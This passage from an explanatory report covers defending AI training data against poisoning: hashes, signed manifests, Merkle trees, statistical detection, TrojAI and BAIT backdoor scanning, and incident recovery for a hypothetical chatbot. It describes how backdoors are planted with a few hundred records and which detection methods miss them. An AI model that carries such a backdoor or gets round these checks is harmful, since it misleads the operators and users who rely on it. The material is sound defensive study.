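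The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so its "shall" requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. These organisations must protect training data against unauthorised access and do their development in dedicated environments with least privilege. They must keep training data that is not based on public sources in those environments. Long, Blythe and colleagues (2026) still describe the code as voluntary in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

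The code became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which repeats much of its wording. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish their own version. Such a standard usually binds a company only if a law or contract requires it or the company claims to comply. The entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), links the standard to no directive or regulation. Following it may therefore be sensible preparation for Article 15, but would not automatically prove compliance.

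Both the UK government's code and the ETSI standard say they are not designed for academics who build AI systems only for research. This leaves a gap, because a company may later train a commercial model on a dataset from a university project. Their access requirements are also general. They tell developers to choose appropriate measures for data and training pipelines but set no maximum number of writers or lifetime for credentials.

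NIST is still preparing its "overlays", which select controls from its general security catalogue and adapt them to AI. It planned to publish the first drafts for comment by the end of June 2026, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. That update also renamed the project, because a presidential order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

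The outline proposes several controls that the joint guidance barely covers, including process isolation, restrictions on who can make changes, and limits on the file formats a system accepts. The outline covers predictive models, such as models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI and for AI developers, and expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The project describes the overlays as guidelines, so they would not by themselves bind a private company.

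As of December 2026, none of these documents legally requires the appliance company to reduce the number of identities that can write to its snapshot, but other laws may require it to secure the data. The UK government says data protection duties may apply when an AI system uses personal data, which the company's ticket database contains.

### How widely do companies use these controls?

Counts of exposed systems and leaked keys partly show which controls prevent an unauthorised write. Few of the AI endpoints that Mysterium VPN counted had HTTP authentication, and most of the exposed n8n servers that Censys found had a critical flaw. Most of the leaked Amazon keys that Truffle Security retested still worked, so their owners had not used short-lived credentials or cancelled the keys.

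These counts show that many operators lack basic controls. They cannot show what share of all AI developers use such controls, because none of the counts would include a company that keeps its training data on a closed network with short-lived credentials.

In the UK government's 2024 consultation on AI security, 80% of respondents endorsed its proposed code and standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But respondents probably care about AI security more than most people do, and supporting a principle is much easier than rebuilding a data pipeline around it.

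Default settings may do more than published advice to determine which controls people use. Hugging Face's optional token limits and the first version of Ray's token login protected only the owners who switched them on.

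## How can altered data be found and repaired?

Any of these controls can fail, so the appliance company also needs a way to detect tampering with its snapshot. The most reliable method is to compare the snapshot with a record made before the intrusion. Without such a record, the company has to look for signs of tampering in the data or the trained model, which is much less reliable.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

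A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single label in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches the one recorded last month, the company can treat the file as unchanged.

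The company can find altered files with a manifest, which lists every file with its own hash. It hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. A hash that differs points to an edited file, while missing or extra names reveal deletions and additions. A single hash for the whole snapshot is less useful because, as Ali and Cassioli (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, it can only match or fail to match. It would show that something had changed among a million conversations, but not what.

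The manifest needs protection too, because an intruder who can write to the bucket could replace a conversation and then enter the new hash in the manifest. The company therefore signs the manifest digitally with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact manifest. An intruder who controls the bucket but not the private key cannot sign an altered manifest. They could still put back an old snapshot with its old manifest, whose signature is genuine, so the signed text should include a date or version number.

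### Checking one file among a million

A manifest for a million files contains about 32 megabytes of hashes, plus the file names. To check one file, a training machine must first load the whole manifest to verify its signature. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the machine check a file without loading the whole manifest.

Suppose the snapshot contains 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files. The company hashes each file, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains after 20 rounds. The company then signs the root.

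To check a file, the training machine hashes it, joins the result to the neighbouring hash and hashes the pair. It repeats this at each of the 20 levels and compares the final result with the signed root. The check needs 20 neighbouring hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of files, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, so checking one file among a billion would take 30. The machine can fetch these hashes from a bucket that an intruder controls, because a false hash would produce a root that doesn't match the signed one.

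The hashes at the bottom of the tree must cover everything that affects training. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) computes each one from a sample's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so flipping one label changes the root hash. The training program checks the root hash before loading any data and stops if the hash does not match. If the appliance company hashed only the text of its conversations, an intruder with the contractor's account could relabel all of them without changing any hash.

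Comparing an old tree with a new one also shows where a change is. The company starts at the two roots and follows only the branches that differ, which takes 20 steps for one altered file. Ali and Cassioli extend this to tables by giving every cell its own hash. In their tests, their tree identified the exact cell that changed, while an ordinary tree identified only the row. Building the more detailed tree took 4 to 30 times as long, but still under a second for tables of up to 800 rows. To find the changed cell, the company needs an authentic copy of the data or a saved copy of the old tree, because the root alone shows only that something changed.

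Checking files one at a time does not reveal deletions. The 20 hashes prove that a file belongs to the signed snapshot, but an intruder could have removed every complaint about a leaking dishwasher and left the other files intact. The company has to compare its full list of files with the snapshot to notice the deletions.

### Why reading a sample is not enough

A company with no old hashes might ask staff to read some records chosen at random. Suppose a dataset has *N* records, an intruder has altered *k* of them and an inspector reads *n*. The first record is unaltered with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If it is, one unaltered record fewer remains, so the chance for the next is (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing every altered record:

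P(miss all) = (*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

When the sample is a small part of the dataset, each factor is close to 1 − *k*/*N*, so the product is about (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. For small *k*/*N* this is close to e^(−*nk*/*N*). The chance of finding at least one altered record is therefore about 1 − e^(−*nk*/*N*), where *nk*/*N* is the average number of altered records in a sample of *n* records.

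The table assumes 250 altered records, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues.

| Records in the dataset | Chance that a sample of 10,000 contains an altered record | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 92% | About 12,000 |
| 100 million | 2.5% | About 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | About 12 million |

One person reading 12 million records at one a minute would need about a hundred years of full-time work. These figures also assume that the inspector recognises every altered record. If the inspector recognises only one in ten, the 92% falls to 22%.

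The same formula applies to a program that checks the hashes of 10,000 randomly chosen files, so the program should instead check every file in the dataset, which is usually practical. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters. If each parameter occupies four bytes, a terabyte of training data would take a little over an hour at that rate, and several machines could share the work.

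### What a matching hash does not prove

A hash check cannot detect changes made after it runs. If the company checks its snapshot at six in the evening and training starts at midnight, an intruder can replace a file at eleven. NSA and its partners partly address this in their guidance. They advise organisations to verify the training database's certificate whenever a training run opens it, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if verification fails. Locked storage also helps, as long as the training job reads the locked version.

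Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, narrows the gap further by hashing data as it arrives in the graphics processor's memory. Training programs shuffle their records, and a normal hash tree depends on their order, so Sentry uses hashes that can be added in any order and keeps a running total for each data supplier. On small test datasets, this was up to 180 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. But Sentry can compare a total with the supplier's signature only after all the records have arrived. By then the model has already trained on them, so a mismatch means discarding that training. Checking each file against a hash tree would reject an altered file before the model trained on it, but it adds work to every read.

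The other, more serious limit is that a signature shows whose key signed the data but not whether the data was good. If an outsider takes over the company's publishing service and adds 250 false conversations before it signs the snapshot, every later check will pass. Signed manifests also fail to catch changes further back in the pipeline, such as a false conversation in the ticket database. Ali and Cassioli assume that the owner's key is safe and that the attacker changes the data only after the owner has published its root. Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that signers are honest and secure.

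Publishing each root in a log whose entries cannot be changed or deleted gives some protection against a stolen key. The thief can still sign a poisoned snapshot, but cannot hide or backdate the signature. The company could compare the log with its own release records and investigate any signature it does not recognise. This would not help if the outsider altered the data just before the service signed a routine release.

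For datasets that list web addresses, the NSA and its partners suggest that the curator publish a hash of each item and that downloaders discard any item whose hash does not match. Someone who bought an expired address could then no longer substitute a new picture. The check would also discard pictures that their owners had only resized, so a dataset protected this way shrinks as the web changes.

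### Provenance records and signing tools

A provenance record shows where a dataset came from and what was done to it. For the appliance company, the record of one night's data cleaning would list the raw export, the version of the cleaning program, the account that ran it and the resulting file, with a hash for each file. *Atlas* (2025) links these records by including the hash of each step's record in the next one, so anyone who rewrites one record breaks the link to every later step. If the company learned that an intruder had altered the cleaning program for a week in September, it could use these records to find every file the program produced that week.

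The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) proposed combining signatures and provenance records so that developers could find which models had trained on a poisoned dataset, ideally before releasing them. This was still a goal in 2026, when an episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS* with Mihai Maruseac, the head of its AI working group, described an ideal supply chain. A company could mark a dataset as unfit and get a list of all the models it has to retrain. Many existing records are weaker than this. Sharif's draft, submitted to the IETF but not a standard, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing software components, record a model's origins without any cryptographic proof.

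Signing tools are more developed for models than for datasets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that puts a list of files and their hashes under one signature. The list can include datasets alongside a model's weights. By July 2026, NVIDIA was signing the new models on its own site, and Kaggle, a site that hosts models and datasets, was adding signatures when users uploaded models. Signing a dataset on its own was still planned for a later version. Maruseac expected this to need few changes because the software already treats a model as a folder of files. Until then, the appliance company could sign its datasets with the general tools that software developers use for other files.

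*Datasig* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a prototype that creates compact fingerprints of datasets and uses them to estimate how similar two datasets are. When the company compared a collection of handwritten digits with half of the same collection, the estimate was 52.5% instead of 50%. The prototype could help identify which dataset a model used, but altering 250 records in a million changes only 0.025% of them, far too little for such an estimate to show.

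### Looking for poison in the data

If poisoned records arrived before anyone hashed them, the company has to judge them by their content. The NSA and its partners recommend using programs to look for statistically unusual records before each training run. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) gives a sample procedure in which a program checks for odd labels or a shift in the data and flags any score above 0.85 as suspicious. A person then decides whether the flagged records look like known kinds of poisoning.

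A program that flags suspicious records can catch crude changes, such as gibberish or a sudden flood of similar complaints. It is less likely to catch a genuine conversation with a false label. False alarms are also a problem when poisoned records are rare. If the program wrongly flags 1% of honest records, it will flag about 10,000 in a dataset of a million. If 250 records were altered and the program catches them all, only about one in 41 flagged records will be poisoned. The program is still useful, because a person can read 10,000 records but not a million. With a billion records, it would raise about ten million false alarms.

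The NSA guidance also suggests watching how the model's performance changes. Slow change usually means that the world has changed since the training data was collected, while abrupt change is more likely to indicate an attack. This is a reasonable way to detect general degradation, but it would rarely reveal a backdoor.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that any attack that works, in a sense they define, is also detectable. Their method needs a dataset known to be clean and a second one that an attacker may have altered. In their example, an attacker adds a small magenta square to some pictures and labels them "airliner", so that a model trained on them will classify a military jet carrying the square as an airliner.

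The test trains one model on each dataset. For each picture, it uses each model to score every possible label between 0 and 1, giving lower scores to labels that would be more unusual compared with that model's examples. It then discards labels that score no higher than a threshold ε. If the two models have no remaining label in common, the test flags the picture as poisoned.

The test flags a picture when the two models keep no label in common. If both datasets are unaltered and independent, each model keeps the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε, so both keep it with probability at least (1 − ε)². The test therefore flags an unaltered picture with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% when ε is 5%. For a picture of a jet with a magenta square, the poisoned model keeps only "airliner" and the clean model rejects that label, so the test flags the picture.

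The guarantee depends heavily on the definition of an effective attack, which requires the poisoned model to accept only the attacker's label and the clean model to reject it. The proof also assumes that the order of records in the clean dataset carries no information, which Esfandiari and colleagues call exchangeability. The model must choose from a fixed set of labels, and the attacker must alter existing records instead of adding new ones. They argue that a sudden increase in the dataset's size would raise suspicion, but the appliance company's dataset grows every month, so 250 extra conversations would not stand out. The company's chatbot also writes free text, which the theorem does not cover.

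In experiments, the test did about as well as the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its miss rate for poisoned pictures was 0.5 percentage points lower and its false alarm rate was 0.2 points lower. On German traffic signs, its miss rate was 1.2 points higher and its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower.

A company that has a clean copy of the same dataset can find every difference by comparing hashes. A statistical test is more useful when the company has an old clean dataset and a newer one with many legitimate changes, because a difference in hashes is then weak evidence of tampering.

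### Scanning the trained model

Sometimes the model is the only evidence because the altered data is unavailable. An intruder may have restored the original snapshot after training, or the company may have bought a finished model without seeing its training data.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded TrojAI, a programme on this problem that started in 2020. Research teams received models and had to identify which ones had backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models for which the scanner has comparable examples, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave consistently. It needs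 far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach.

The report measures detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC for trigger inversion in selected rounds of the competition.

| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
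|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifier | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network traffic classifier | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is surprising because the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That round's conditions largely explain the difference. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and the organisers included a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

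BAIT, a method from Purdue University, searches for the fixed response that an attacker has trained a model to give to a trigger. It tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of that response. If the model then continues with the same text, with unusually high probability across many ordinary prompts, that text is probably the attacker's. The search can be done without knowing the trigger. On 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

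BAIT might therefore find a backdoor that made the appliance company's chatbot always give the same refund message, but it would probably struggle with one that made a coding agent write different harmful code each time. Weaker backdoors may also go undetected. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker may accept a low success rate if many people use the model, and that such a backdoor may leave fainter signs. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor, for example, would not have qualified for the competition.

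A positive scan does not prove an intrusion, because models can develop similar weaknesses without any tampering, for instance by learning that cows always stand on grass. A positive scan is a reason to investigate, but a clean one is weak evidence that the data was sound.

### Dating the first bad write

Suppose the appliance company discovers on 20 November that an outsider has been using the labelling contractor's account. It first cancels the account's credentials, because the outsider could otherwise alter the repaired data. It also copies the logs and suspect snapshots before changing any data, since they are evidence.

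The company then has to find the earliest change. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample procedure for stolen cloud credentials, staff search the storage access logs for times, network addresses and the attacker's actions. The procedure focuses on stolen data, so a company worried about poisoning has to look especially closely at writes and deletions. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* recommends recording which user handled which data, so that the company could treat everything the stolen account touched as suspect.

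In this case, the log shows the first login from an unfamiliar address on 9 September and the first label change from that address on 3 October. If the log is complete, the 30 September snapshot is clean. If some changes may be missing from it, only the 31 August snapshot is older than the first known login. If the log begins on 1 September because the company deletes older entries, the outsider may have had access before then.

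The company also dates the change by comparing each month's manifest with the previous one and looking for edits that nobody approved. A conversation from September will naturally be missing from earlier manifests, but a label from June that changed in October needs an explanation. The earliest unexplained edit may be older than anything in the access log.

The company decides to restore the August snapshot and checks it against its signed root. It then re-imports the later conversations from the ticket database, which the contractor's account could not change, and pays somebody else to label them. The 90-day lock on finished snapshots protects the August copy only until 29 November, so the company might have lost that copy if it had discovered the intrusion a month later.

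### Retraining

Ali and Cassioli point out that when a company learns that a partner's dataset was altered, downloading an authentic copy fixes future training but not the model already in service. They suggest that the number of changed labels can decide the response, with two flipped labels needing only minor retraining and thousands calling for a full investigation. However, which records changed, and whether they share an unusual phrase, matters more than the number, because an attacker may need only a few hundred records to plant a backdoor.

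The appliance company can go back to using the August chatbot while it trains a replacement. If the company starts from a clean base model each month, it needs one training run. If each version continues from the one before, it has to return to the August version and repeat the September and October training with repaired data. The company also has to check the hashes of any checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Maruseac describes a case where interns altered a checkpoint and the training job restarted from it.

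Repair costs more the earlier the altered data entered training. A developer that finds altered data in the final fine-tuning set can repeat that stage alone. If the data was used in pretraining, the developer has to repeat pretraining and everything after it, which is by far the most expensive option. A cheaper alternative is to train the existing model further on clean data. This weakened the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested, but the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' work survived it. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. Even a weakened backdoor would be too risky in a chatbot that can approve refunds.

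If retraining takes weeks, the company can meanwhile look for the trigger in the altered records and block it. TrojAI researchers trained simple detectors on language models' internal activity to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best AUC for each backdoor had a median of 0.993 across 40 models. Each detector needed examples with the known trigger, so the company can use this method only after it has identified the trigger.

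### When no clean snapshot exists

What the company can repair depends on what it kept.

| What the company has from before the intrusion | What it can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A signed snapshot | Restore it and add later records from their source | Time, and labels added since |
| A signed manifest only | Keep records whose hashes still match, and check the rest | The original version of anything edited or deleted |
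| Unaltered source records only | Clean and label everything again | All earlier labelling work |
| Nothing | Discard whatever the intruder could have changed, or accept the risk | Many honest records, or confidence in the model |

Labelling is often the largest cost. At one minute per conversation, relabelling a million conversations would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of work for one person. Discarding records is quicker, but if the intruder controlled the processing workers, the company might have to discard everything those workers had saved. Filtering out suspicious records costs less than either option, but a filter cannot find a deleted complaint because it examines only the records that remain.

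A company that accepts the risk can at least limit what the model is allowed to do, for instance by having an employee approve every refund.

A company can keep old manifests as a safeguard long after it has deleted the conversations, because they take up little space. The hashes for a million files take up 32 megabytes, so ten years of monthly lists would need less than 4 gigabytes. If a record is short and predictable, somebody could guess its text, hash the guess and compare the result with the manifest. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it, but it then has to keep those values for as long as it needs the manifest.
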